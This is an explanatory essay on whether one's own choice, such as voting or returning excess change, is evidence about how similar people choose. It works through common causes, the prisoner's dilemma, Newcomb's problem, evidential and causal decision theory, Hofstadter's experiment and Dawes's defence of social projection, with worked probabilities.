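# Does your own honesty or vote tell you what similar people will do?

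## The question, and how one choice can be evidence about another

People who resemble one another tend to behave alike because they share temperaments, upbringings, news and weather. A person who makes a decision therefore learns a little about how similar people are deciding. Psychologists study whether people draw that inference and how useful it is to them. Philosophers ask whether it could ever be a reason to choose one option over another.

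Suppose a voter in a national election with several million voters is unsure whether to go to the polls. The trip would take her an hour, and her ballot will almost certainly not decide the result. Whether she votes or stays at home, her choice gives her some reason to think that others with her politics and her doubts are doing the same. Similarly, a customer might find, at the door of a large supermarket, that the cashier has given him twenty dollars too much in change. Nobody else noticed, and the shop will never miss it. If he returns the money, he learns something about himself, and perhaps something about how many of that day's other customers would have done the same.

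This evidence matters more to the voter than to the customer, because she wants people like her to turn out in today's election, while he has no stake in what other customers do with their change this afternoon. He mostly learns what sort of place he lives in.

A coin of unknown bias is the simplest model of this kind of learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that one toss landing heads is evidence that the next will too, although the first doesn't affect the second. The customer's own choice corresponds to one toss, and the bias to the honesty of people like him. How much he learns from his choice depends on how unsure he was about their honesty beforehand. Someone who has already seen a thousand tosses learns almost nothing from one more.

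### Four ways two choices can go together

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that if two events occur together more often than they would if they were independent, then either one causes the other or some earlier event causes both (*Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020). For human choices, it helps to divide the explanations slightly more finely, into influence, common cause, prediction and chance.

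The plainest way one person's choice can be evidence about another's is through influence, as when one spouse leaves to vote and the other comes along. *Is Voting Contagious?* (Nickerson, 2008) measured this by sending canvassers to homes with two registered voters. Whoever opened the door heard either an appeal to vote or, as a placebo, a pitch about recycling, and Nickerson then compared turnout among the people who had not come to the door. In both experiments, 60 per cent of the propensity to vote passed to the other member of the household. The effect does not seem to spread far. *Examining Voting Spillover Effects of Text Message Reminders* (Lindgren, Nyman and Oskarsson, 2025) reports a much larger experiment in Sweden, which covered more than three million people and used text messages instead of visits. The message raised turnout by 0.3 percentage points. About half of that passed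 to other members of the household, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero, and almost nothing passed to colleagues at work. Strangers who never meet have no way to influence each other.

A common cause can link two people's choices even if neither affects the other. Rain on election day, for example, may keep two strangers in the same town at home. Damsbo-Svendsen and Hansen (2023) reviewed 34 studies of rain and turnout, and the vast majority found lower turnout when it rained. In their own analysis of a complete electorate, each centimetre of rain on election day cut turnout by 0.95 percentage points. Temperament and upbringing can link choices in the same way, but more slowly.

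Reichenbach's own example is a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is bad on one night in ten, and that each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is then ill on 17 per cent of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on about 3 per cent of nights, but the true figure is 7.3 per cent. A manager who hears that the leading man is ill should raise her estimate of the chance that the leading lady is ill from 17 per cent to about 43 per cent. But if she already knows that the food was bad, she puts that chance at 80 per cent, and hearing about the leading man doesn't change it. Reichenbach called this "screening off", meaning that something already known makes a further fact uninformative. A person's own choice can lose its value as evidence in the same way.

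Prediction is a less obvious link between choices. A farmer leaves eggs and a cash box by the roadside because she expects passers-by to pay. She decides to trust them before they pay, so their payment cannot have caused her decision. Her trust and their payment go together because she has judged the local people correctly. Strictly speaking, this is another common cause, since the customers' character shapes both her prediction and whether they pay. It deserves separate treatment because she is responding to what she thinks they will do, whereas two strangers kept indoors by the rain are not responding to each other. Much of what people call reputation also works through prediction.

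Two people may also match by chance. In a country where 80 per cent of citizens vote, two unconnected citizens will make the same choice 68 per cent of the time, because both vote in 64 per cent of such pairs and both abstain in 4 per cent. One matching pair is therefore weak evidence that their choices are connected. Only matching above that rate needs explaining, and even then long records can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen over the past few centuries, so bread tends to be more expensive in years when the water is higher, yet there is no reason to think that the two share a cause. Turnout in two towns could likewise happen to drift the same way over several decades and give the false impression of a shared cause.

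### The prisoner's dilemma and a measure of the evidence

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual case for asking how much any of these links is worth to a chooser, because it specifies exactly what each player gains or loses. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried out such a game in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners in separate cells, each of whom can confess and betray the other.

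In a version with money, two strangers each receive $10. Each can keep it or pass it to the other, and the experimenter doubles any money passed. They choose without communicating and never meet again. Keeping the money is called defecting, and passing it is called cooperating, which in general means taking the action that is worse for oneself but good for the group. In each cell of the table, the first amount goes to the chooser and the second to the other player.

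| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser cooperates | $20, $20 | $0, $30 |
| Chooser defects | $30, $0 | $10, $10 |

If the other player cooperates, the chooser gets $30 by defecting and $20 by cooperating. If the other player defects, the chooser gets $10 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is $10 better either way, so game theorists say it dominates. But the same reasoning holds for the other player, and two people who follow it leave with $10 each when they could have had $20 each. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if defecting alone has the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then cooperating alone, whatever the amounts.

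The two play only once, which matters because in a repeated game a player can punish a defection in the next round, and that may give the other an ordinary reason to cooperate. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the colleagues did not defect in every round. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, pointed out that this did not show it would be irrational to defect in a single play.

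Voting resembles the game, but with many players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that voters and abstainers share the benefits of a good result equally, and that the benefits arrive all at once when enough people have voted. An extra vote therefore changes nothing when the total is well short of that threshold or well past it, whereas each act of cooperation in the table above always gives somebody $20.

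The strength of the evidence that one player's choice gives about the other's can be written as a single number, the evidential correlation, or C:

C = P(other cooperates, given that the chooser cooperates) − P(other cooperates, given that the chooser defects)

C is zero when the two choices are independent and 1 when the players always do the same thing. It is negative if one player's cooperation makes the other's less likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 pairs of people from the same town play the game once.

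| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser cooperates | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Chooser defects | 18 | 22 | 40 |

Of the 60 choosers who cooperated, 42 (70 per cent) had a partner who cooperated. Of the 40 who defected, 18 (45 per cent) had a partner who cooperated. So C is 0.70 − 0.45, or 0.25. The two players made the same choice in 64 of the 100 pairs, which makes the link look stronger than C does. But with 60 per cent of people cooperating, about 52 pairs would match even if the choices were independent.

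The count doesn't show where the correlation comes from. The players in this table could be friends who had talked each other into cooperating, or strangers who grew up with the same schools and the same church. If they are friends, a player who cooperates may have caused the other to cooperate, and that clearly counts in favour of cooperating. The puzzle is whether the correlation also counts in favour of cooperating when the players are strangers and neither influences the other.

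### Newcomb's problem and two theories of choice

Decision theorists usually argue about the strangers through a thought experiment that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) brought to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A chooser faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box or take both. A being with an excellent record of predicting such choices, including those of many people similar to the chooser, has already made its prediction. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that the chooser would take both.

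Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the results. Its followers weigh each possible result by its probability given the act. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, they take only the opaque box, because a person who does so can expect $900,000 on average, while a person who takes both boxes can expect $101,000.

Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that would bring about the best results. Its followers point out that the million is already either in the box or absent, and that nothing the chooser does now can change that. They therefore assign the same probability to the box being full whichever act they are considering. Taking both boxes is then always worth $1,000 more than taking one, so they take both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an act that is good news without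 doing any good as "auspicious but not efficacious."

The two camps agree about most decisions. Studying for an exam, for example, makes a student more likely to pass and is also good news about whether she will. The theories disagree only when an act is evidence of something it does not cause, and there each side has a case that is awkward for the other. One-boxers point out that they leave richer. Causal theorists reply that the predictor is rewarding irrationality. They can add that anyone who sees the problem coming should make themselves a one-boxer beforehand, even though taking one box is still a mistake when the time comes to choose. Causal theorists prefer medical cases. Suppose that one inherited condition causes both a disease and a liking for some pleasant, harmless habit. Giving up the habit would be good news about one's health but would not improve it. Causal theorists think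 that giving it up would therefore be pointless, and that one-boxing is pointless for the same reason.

The two strangers with $10 each are in much the same position as Newcomb's chooser, and Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two puzzles are the same. An evidential theorist who cared only about her own winnings would use the invented counts above to compare her options. If she cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.70, so she expects $14. If she defects, she has a 0.45 chance of $30 and a 0.55 chance of $10, so she expects $19. She therefore keeps the money. Her expected gain from cooperating is $20 × C − $10, so she would pass the money on only if C exceeded 0.5. A causal theorist with the same selfish aims never passes it on, because he assigns the same probability to the other player's cooperation whatever he does himself. He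 therefore expects to be $10 worse off if he cooperates, at any value of C, including 1.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The question of what your own vote or honesty reveals about other people contains several questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

Researchers can test whether the correlation exists by comparing pairs of people, as in the table of a hundred pairs. They can use experimental designs like Nickerson's to separate the part due to influence from the part due to shared traits and circumstances.

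How much a person's own choice tells them about other people's depends on what they already know. A researcher who looks at the table knows only that the players come from one town, but the players know more. A voter on election day has usually seen polls and past turnout figures, and she knew before she decided whether she is the dutiful type. Each of these facts can do what the bad food did for the theatre manager. C could be 0.25 across a whole population even if hardly anyone in it could learn much from their own decision when they made it.

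Counting pairs cannot settle whether such evidence is a reason to act, because people who agree on every number still disagree about it. Lewis held that a prisoner should defect however certain he was that his partner would decide as he did. An evidential theorist might also defect, or stay at home on election day, because she thinks that C is too small in her case to make cooperating or voting worthwhile. If both defected, an observer could not tell from their behaviour which theory either one held.

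## The philosophical argument for cooperating with people who think alike

In the game with $10 each, an evidential theorist will cooperate with a stranger only if C is above 0.5. This threshold depends on the payoffs, and Lewis chose payoffs that bring it close to zero. If it were 0.5 in every prisoner's dilemma, the evidence from one's own choice would hardly ever matter.

### Two prisoners and a million dollars

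In Lewis's version, each prisoner sits alone with a transparent box containing $1,000, which he may take or leave. Leaving it earns him nothing, but his partner then receives $1,000,000. Taking the money therefore counts as defecting. As before, the first amount in each cell goes to the chooser.

| | Other leaves the $1,000 | Other takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser leaves the $1,000 | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 | $0, $1,001,000 |
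| Chooser takes the $1,000 | $1,001,000, $0 | $1,000, $1,000 |

The amounts are those in Newcomb's boxes. In both puzzles the chooser can take a thousand dollars and may also get a million, but nothing he does now can affect whether he gets the million. The only difference is that Newcomb's million depends on a prediction and the prisoner's depends on his partner. Lewis removed this difference in steps. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the chooser can't influence it. Nobody has to believe the prediction either, since a machine could run some process and pay out according to the result. One such process would be to build a replica of the chooser, put it in the same predicament and see what it does. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same position, such as a fellow prisoner. He is a poor copy, but he may still predict the chooser slightly better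 than a coin toss would.

How much better he has to be follows from the payoffs. Let p be the probability that the other prisoner cooperates given that the chooser does, and q the probability that he cooperates given that the chooser defects, so that C = p − q. The chooser can then expect:

from cooperating: $1,000,000 × p

from defecting: $1,000,000 × q + $1,000

Evidential theory favours cooperating if $1,000,000 × C is more than $1,000, so C must be above 0.001. Lewis expressed the same result in terms of the chance that a chooser matches his partner, meaning that both make the same choice. A chooser who cooperates matches his partner with probability p, and one who defects matches him with probability 1 − q. The average of these probabilities is (1 + C)/2, so the theory favours cooperating when the average exceeds 0.5005.

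This average differs from the share of pairs that match. In the country with 80 per cent turnout, a citizen who votes has an 80 per cent chance of matching a stranger, and one who abstains has a 20 per cent chance. The average of these two chances is exactly one half, so C is zero, even though 68 per cent of unconnected pairs match, a share far above 0.5005.

In both money games, the C that an evidential theorist needs is the cost of cooperating divided by what she gains if the other player cooperates. That is $10/$20, or 0.5, in the first game and $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.001, in Lewis's. Lewis added that the ratio may be somewhat higher if extra money matters less to people the more they have. For example, someone who values a million dollars only a hundred times as much as a thousand would need a C of 0.01.

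Philosophers still disagree about whether the two puzzles are the same. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, describes the objection that Lewis overlooked differences in what the two choosers know. José Luis Bermúdez also challenged Lewis's argument, and Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defended it against him. The threshold holds either way, because it depends only on the payoffs and the two probabilities. Lewis's more practical point was that nobody can dismiss Newcomb's problem as science fiction, since prisoner's dilemmas are common in ordinary life, though he did not show that dilemmas with a ratio of one to a thousand are common.

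### Caring about the other player

Suppose instead that two strangers who will never meet again play a game that puts their lives at risk. Cooperating exposes a player to a 1 per cent risk of death. Defecting avoids that risk but exposes the other player to a 2 per cent risk. Each player is safer defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, each faces a 2 per cent risk, compared with 1 per cent if both cooperate.

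A player who cares only about her own survival adds one percentage point to her risk by cooperating, but her cooperation is also evidence that her risk from the other player is 2 × C points lower. She therefore needs a C above 0.5 to favor cooperating, which is five hundred times what Lewis's prisoner needs.

Most people are not that indifferent to a stranger's death. Let K, for kindness, be the value she puts on the other player's life as a fraction of the value she puts on her own. Her cooperation spares him two points of risk, which are worth 2 × K to her. When both reasons are counted, she should cooperate if K + C exceeds 0.5. A K of 0.3 and a C of 0.25 would be enough together, though neither would be alone. This sum slightly overstates the case for cooperating, because he runs a 1 per cent risk if he cooperates too, and a kind player minds that. The exact condition is that K + C −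 KC/2 exceeds 0.5, but the correction makes little difference when K and C are both small. The sum also leaves out a third possible reason, that the other player may have predicted her choice and be responding to it.

Kindness can justify cooperating without an unusual decision theory. A causal theorist ignores the correlation C, but he too cooperates if his kindness K is above 0.5, because his act makes the other player safer. When the threshold is lower, less kindness is needed, just as less correlation is. In Lewis's game, the chooser can give his partner a million dollars by giving up a thousand, so he only has to value a dollar for his partner at more than a tenth of a cent for himself. The two-person dilemmas where the evidential argument is easiest to satisfy are therefore the ones where a very faint concern for the other person would also be enough. The argument makes a practical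 difference only to someone whose K is below the threshold and whose C makes up the rest.

### Hofstadter's twenty friends

Lewis's argument concerns people who are only slightly alike. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter started from the opposite extreme and tried the idea out on people he knew. He reported the result in his June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985).

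He wrote to twenty friends and asked each for a single letter, C to cooperate or D to defect, which would count as that person's move against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would earn $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator would earn $5 and the cooperator nothing. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected, and a lone defector would get $95. The magazine provided the money. He told the friends not to consult anyone and to earn as much as possible for themselves, whether or not others earned more.

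Hofstadter hoped they would all reason as follows. If reasoning settles the question, it gives every rational person the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in different states both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. So all rational players will send the same letter. Each gets $57 if they all send C but only $19 if they all send D, so a rational player sends C. Hofstadter called people superrational if they reason this way and count on others to do the same.

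He denied that this involved any magic. If other people's answers to the division problem were sealed in envelopes, a pupil who wrote 49, checked her work and changed it to 39 would then expect to find 39 in the envelopes. She wouldn't think the answers inside had changed, only that she had been wrong about them.

Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Howard (1988) notes in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that most players seemed to accept the dominance argument, and the reasons Hofstadter printed support this. Dorothy Denning defected because she would do at least as well by defecting, whatever the others did. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the decision and wanted to cooperate, but could not justify it, because his choice would not affect anyone else's. Martin Gardner said the dilemma was like Newcomb's paradox, and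 defected with regret.

The cooperators whose reasons he printed did not use the superrational argument either. Chris Morgan tossed a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about a small sum earned by cooperating than a larger one earned by defecting. Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector.

Scott Buresh came closest to using his own mind as evidence. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and correctly estimated that six or seven of the twenty would cooperate. He then worked out that he would earn about three times as much by defecting, and defected. He treated his estimate as a fact about the others that he could exploit, and saw no reason in it to cooperate.

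Hofstadter thought Buresh had overlooked that other careful calculators would run the same calculation and defect too. But a causal theorist can agree that all rational players choose alike and still hold that they all defect, because choosing alike doesn't determine which choice they make. To justify cooperating, a player has to compare everyone cooperating with everyone defecting, as though she were choosing for all twenty. In effect this is evidential reasoning with C set at 1.

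Real friends are less alike than that. With these payoffs, a player expects $3 × p from each opponent if she cooperates and $1 + $4 × q if she defects, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if C is above (1 + q)/3. Buresh thought about three in ten of the others would cooperate, and a player who takes that as her q needs a C above roughly 0.43. An evidential theorist who doubted that her friends' choices were so closely correlated with her own would have defected, as the majority did.

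Thinking alike can even count against cooperating. Hofstadter describes a game that his friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, devised for twenty people from the same high-school class. Each sits alone with a button, and anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, they all get $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is the better bet only if the chance that all nineteen others hold back is above one in ten. If they decide independently and are equally likely to hold back, that requires each to have at least an 89 per cent chance of doing so. A player who wavers has reason to think that the others are wavering too, which makes pressing more attractive. She can also expect them to notice this. Hofstadter would not have pressed the button, but Wolf would have.

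### The causal reply

Nagel gives the same reason for defecting as causal theorists do. It applies equally in Lewis's game, where a prisoner who leaves the $1,000 ends up that much poorer than if he had taken it, even if his partner is his identical twin.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis traced the disagreement to two kinds of "if". One-boxers rely on sentences like "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire", which is probably true. Two-boxers rely on "if I took only one box, I would be a thousand dollars poorer than I will be", which is true. Both camps can accept both sentences, but they disagree about which one a chooser should act on.

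The dominance principle, which says to take the option that is better in every case, does not settle the dispute. A lazy student might reason that she will either pass or fail, and that either way she would rather not have studied. Everyone rejects this reasoning, so the principle needs some restriction. Causal theorists apply it only when the chooser's act has no effect on which case holds. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential theory, applies it only when the act is no evidence of which case holds. Weirich (2015), in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, points out that each side has its own version of the principle, so neither can use it to refute the other. Both versions rule out the student's reasoning, but only the causal version applies to prisoners who think alike, because each prisoner's choice is evidence of the other's but has no effect on it.

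Exact copies give evidential theorists a stronger case. Leslie (1991) imagines a perfect double in another part of the universe who is bound to throw a stone whenever Leslie does. Leslie's throw doesn't cause the double's throw but does guarantee it, which Leslie calls "quasi-causing". If Leslie wanted a stone thrown there, throwing one here would be as good a way as any. The essay *Can you control the past?* likewise treats deterministic twins as a case that shows causal theory is wrong.

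Many people are drawn to the argument for cooperating with an exact copy of themselves but hesitate to apply it to an ordinary stranger. In evidential theory, the two cases differ only in degree. If a C of 1 is a reason to cooperate, a C of 0.1 is a tenth as much of a reason, and the payoffs determine whether that is enough. A causal theorist doesn't count C as a reason to cooperate in either case. But intuitions about exact copies are little help in estimating C between two people who happen to share a party or a home town.

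### Who ends up richer

One-boxers win more money than two-boxers, and taunt them by asking, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. Lewis asked whether even people who think one-boxing is rational should accept this answer, and concluded that they need not.

Lewis imagines a predictor who announces that from now on he will leave the million only for people about to make the choice that is irrational by evidential standards. A chooser who believes him then has strong evidence that this choice comes with a million dollars, which makes it rational by those same standards. The choice can't be both rational and irrational, so the predictor cannot carry out his plan. An evidential theorist therefore never has to admit that irrational choosers got riches she could foresee. Causal theorists can consistently still hold that the riches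 prove nothing, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

Later writers have mostly refined these positions. *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow, 2021) defends Lewis's view that the taunt does not resolve the debate. In the paper, a two-boxer concludes that the mark of a rational person is creating wealth in the long run, rather than having it. A one-boxer forgoes $1,000, however rich she was to begin with.

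In a prisoner's dilemma, whether cooperators can ask defectors "why ain'cha rich?" depends on who meets whom. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* points out that two followers of evidential theory who know that they are alike leave Lewis's game with a million each, while two followers of causal theory leave with a thousand each. But if cooperators and defectors meet at random, the defectors end up richer. In Hofstadter's trial, the fourteen defectors could have asked the question. Cooperators come out ahead on average only if they meet each other often enough, that is, if C is above the threshold.

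### The tickle defence

Even an evidential theorist may find that her C is close to zero, because of what she knows about herself. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this argument to show that evidential theorists can reach the same verdicts as causal theorists. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) retells the story that gives the argument its name, the tickle defence. Suppose a chooser in Newcomb's problem feels a tickle in his little finger if and only if the million is in the box. Once he has checked for the tickle, his choice gives him no further evidence about the money. Eells thought that knowing one's own beliefs and desires could have the same effect.

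Suppose that in half of all towns, 80 per cent of people feel inclined to trust strangers, and in the other half only 20 per cent do. Wherever they live, people who feel the inclination cooperate 90 per cent of the time, and everyone else cooperates 10 per cent of the time. Two players come from the same town but don't know which kind it is. A player who cooperates should put the chance that the other cooperates at about 62 per cent, and one who defects should put it at about 38 per cent. C is therefore 0.23.

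Now suppose that one player notices, before she decides, that she feels inclined to trust the other. This suggests that she comes from a trusting town, and the chance that the other player cooperates rises to about 64 per cent. That chance then stays the same whether she cooperates or defects, so her C falls to zero. The town affects her choice only through her inclination, which she has already taken into account.

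In symbols, let T be everything that the chooser believes and wants, and let G be the common cause, which here is the kind of town. Eells's first premise is that G can affect the act only by way of T:

P(act, given T and G) = P(act, given T and not G)

His second premise is that she knows T. It follows that her act is no evidence about G:

P(G, given T and the act) = P(G, given T)

If G was the only link between her choice and the other player's, her act is no evidence about his choice either. This is the same screening off as in the example of the theatre manager who already knew the food was bad.

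The second premise is easier to doubt, because people do not always know what they want. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Ahmed's book, objects that decision theory requires people only to choose what is best by their actual beliefs and desires, which they can do without being able to say what those desires are. Suppose that the player in the example reads her own inclinations correctly nine times in ten, and that she reads herself as trusting. If she cooperates, the chance that the other player does so is still about 64 per cent. If she defects, it falls to 50 per cent, because defecting suggests that she misread herself. Her C is then 0.14, more than half of what it was before she looked inward.

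Some defenders reply that people gain the missing self-knowledge by deliberating. As a person leans towards an act, she learns what she wants and revises her expectations before she commits herself. Khan examines a model of this kind by Simon Huttegger and finds that it leads an evidential theorist to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The model works less well when a chooser has reason to reverse every decision she approaches, as when someone tries to avoid Death by going to whichever city Death has not predicted. The answer then depends on further assumptions about how she gains self-knowledge. The commentary on Ahmed raises a simpler difficulty, which is that the act would still be news to her until she is sure what she will do, and by then she has finished deciding.

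The first premise matters more for people who think alike. Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), accepts the tickle defence for medical cases. If a gene causes both cancer and smoking, it presumably causes smoking by making people want to smoke, and a person can notice that desire. But he does not think the defence works for every prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners may have similar motives and also reason from those motives to a decision in similar ways. A prisoner can know exactly how much he wants the money and how much he likes his partner, and still not know what he will decide. When he finds out, he learns something about anyone who reasons as he does. Eells had ruled this out by assuming that the common cause has no significant effect on the rule a person uses to decide. Eells and Sober, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, later defended evidential theory with assumptions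 about rational deliberation instead of Eells's original assumption about the form of the common cause.

Extra information can also strengthen a correlation. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* gives the example of a voter who looks up past results and finds that she has backed the winner in every election. Her next vote would then be better evidence of who will win than it was before she looked.

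The defence is therefore strongest for people who know their own motives well and have a settled habit of acting on them. Someone who has returned excess change all her life learns almost nothing about other people by doing it again, while someone who is torn and surprised by what she does learns more. Lewis's prisoner needs a C of only 0.001, so a small gap in his self-knowledge could leave a C that high. In the $10 game, the gap would have to leave a C above 0.5.

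Another way to keep the correlation without denying the self-knowledge is updateless decision theory, the view that one should follow the policy one would have chosen before learning one's particular situation. On this view, the player who notices that she feels trusting should still act on the policy she would have picked beforehand, when C was 0.23. The drawback is that she has to act on probabilities she knows are out of date.

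### Very large populations

Even when C is far too small to affect a choice involving only two people, it can matter a great deal to someone who cares about a large population. Suppose a woman and a million other people each choose between a 1 per cent risk of death for themselves and a 2 per cent risk for a stranger, each with a different partner, and C between her choice and each of theirs is 0.001. If she cooperates, she should expect about a thousand more of them to cooperate than if she defects. Each of those thousand takes on a 1 per cent risk and spares someone else a 2 per cent risk, so she should expect about ten fewer deaths.

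If she values a stranger's life at a tenth of her own, she has no reason to cooperate when she considers only her own game. She would take on one point of risk to spare her partner two, which are worth only a fifth of a point to her. But ten strangers' lives are worth as much to her as her own, and the four-fifths of a point she loses by cooperating is trivial by comparison. She should therefore cooperate according to evidential reasoning, but defect according to causal reasoning, because her choice doesn't affect what the thousand do.

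The million makes no difference to someone who cares only about herself. Of all those people, only her own partner can put her at risk. Her cooperation is news that this risk is lower by 0.002 percentage points, and it costs her a whole point. (An election is different, because everyone's ballots bear on a result that she has to live with.)

It also matters whom she cares about. The people whose choices go along with hers take on the extra risk, and their partners benefit. If she cares more than twice as much about people like herself as about those partners, learning that a thousand more people like her are cooperating is bad news. And with so many people involved, the outcome depends on C, which she can hardly know. If C were −0.001 instead of 0.001, her cooperation would be a sign of ten more deaths, and she could not tell which value was correct by examining her own mind.

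## How far one choice should shift an estimate of what others do

A chooser can work out what C should be from how much she already knows about other people, though nobody can find it by introspection. The easiest case is a chooser who knows nothing about other people.

### A sample of one

*The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) describes an urn of 100 chips, each blue or red, in which every mixture from no blue chips to all blue chips is equally likely. Someone draws one chip, and it is blue. Before the draw, each of the 101 possible mixtures had a probability of about 0.0099. A blue chip is more likely to come from a mostly blue urn, so the probability of the mixture with 80 blue chips rises to 0.0158, and that of the all-red mixture drops to zero. Averaging over the mixtures with these new probabilities gives a 0.67 chance of drawing blue again.

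Her own choice can take the place of the chip. Let x be the share of people who cooperate, and suppose that she starts with a uniform prior, which means that she thinks every value of x from 0 to 1 equally likely. For any given x, the chance that she and a particular stranger both cooperate is x². The average of x over all the possibilities is 1/2 and the average of x² is 1/3, so:

P(other cooperates, given that she cooperates) = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3

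The chance that she defects and the stranger cooperates is x(1 − x), which averages 1/6, so:

P(other cooperates, given that she defects) = (1/6) ÷ (1/2) = 1/3

C is therefore 1/3. That is a lot to learn from one choice, but not enough to favor cooperating in the game with $10 each. An evidential theorist with this prior would expect $13.33 from cooperating and $16.67 from defecting, so she would keep the money, though she would leave the $1,000 in Lewis's game. Krueger, Ullrich and Chen (2016) go further in *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, holding that a self-interested player who can only predict that the other will match her has no reason not to cooperate. That would follow if she were sure of a match, but when the chance of a match is two in three, whether she has reason to cooperate depends on the payoffs.

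### Dawes's defence of projection

Psychologists worked out this arithmetic while arguing over whether social projection, the practice of predicting other people's choices from one's own, is a bias. In 1977 Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "Repent!" Those who agreed estimated on average that 62 per cent of students would agree, while those who refused estimated 29 per cent. Ross and his colleagues called this gap the false consensus effect and treated it as an error, because the two estimates could not both be right.

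The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in papers of 1989 and 1990, and again in *A message from psychologists to economists* (Dawes, 1999), that much of this consensus need not be false. If two people each draw a chip from the same bag, and one gets blue and the other red, they should give different estimates of the mixture. At least one estimate will be wrong, but neither person has reasoned badly. A single draw should shift the estimate, because if it didn't, neither should the second or the third, and even a sample of 100,000 would change nothing. The students' estimates were 33 points apart, the gap that a uniform prior gives, but this does not show that they reasoned that way.

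Critics had also pointed out that people's estimates of others tend to err towards their own choices. Dawes replied that estimates based on any sample tend to err towards that sample. For example, a researcher who weighs five randomly chosen students and happens to get heavy ones will overestimate the average weight of the student body.

Another objection was that a person's own choice is not picked at random. Dawes replied by asking why a student's own decision should tell her any more or less about Stanford than the decision of the student before her. This reasoning justifies some projection but also limits it. Krueger and Clement conclude that one's own choice should count exactly as much as a randomly chosen stranger's. Suppose a student starts with no idea how many others would wear the sign, and would wear it herself. If she then hears that one randomly chosen stranger refused, her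 estimate should return to 50 per cent. Krueger and Clement use the name "truly false consensus effect" only for giving one's own choice more weight than that, as the people in their experiments did.

Dawes had most trouble with colleagues who accepted his conclusion only for small groups. He had shown them an example in which three people answer yes or no to two questions. One person says yes to the first question, and two say yes to the second. Someone who says yes to a question without knowing which of the two it is should put the probability that it is the more popular one at 2/3. She should then expect 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or 5/9, of the group to have said yes to it. If she says no, she should expect 4/9. These estimates have a smaller average squared error than guessing one half every time (2/81 against 1/36). The colleagues agreed, but said this worked only because each person's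 answer was a third of the total she was estimating. Dawes thought they could not accept a statistical link without a causal explanation.

The colleagues had a point about this example. The link reverses if each person leaves her own answer out of the count, a calculation that Dawes did not do. Someone who says yes should then expect either of the other two to say yes with probability 1/3, and someone who says no should expect it with probability 2/3. But the inference to other people holds in a large population with the same two rates, which is the case the colleagues doubted. One person's answer is a negligible part of the total there, so the estimates of 5/9 and 4/9 apply to strangers, and C is 1/9.

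Dawes also observed that hardly anyone objects to the same inference in the other direction, from a group to one of its members. A patient who hears that one operation succeeds twice as often as another will choose the first, without knowing how either works. Correlation is symmetric, so one member's case is also evidence about the group's rate.

### What the chooser already knows

Few people are as ignorant as the person with the uniform prior. A convenient way to describe someone who knows a little more is a Beta distribution, which works like a tally with two numbers, a and b. The chance that the next person cooperates is a/(a + b). Each cooperator she sees adds one to a, and each defector adds one to b. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), as if she had already seen one of each. Her own choice goes into the tally like anybody else's:

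after cooperating: (a + 1)/(a + b + 1)

after defecting: a/(a + b + 1)

C = 1/(a + b + 1)

Suppose two people both expect 80 per cent of their neighbours to cooperate. One has a vague impression, Beta(8, 2), which gives a C of 1/11, or about 0.09. The other has long experience, Beta(80, 20), which gives a C of 1/101, or about 0.01. C can also be higher than 1/3. Someone who thinks that a town is either almost entirely honest or almost entirely dishonest might start from Beta(0.25, 0.25), which gives a C of 2/3. That would be enough for an evidential theorist to cooperate in the $10 game.

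Suppose a person starts from the uniform prior and watches n randomly chosen people face the same choice. Her tally is then n + 2, so C = 1/(n + 3), whatever they chose.

| Other people observed | C |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3, or 0.33 |
| 10 | 1/13, or 0.077 |
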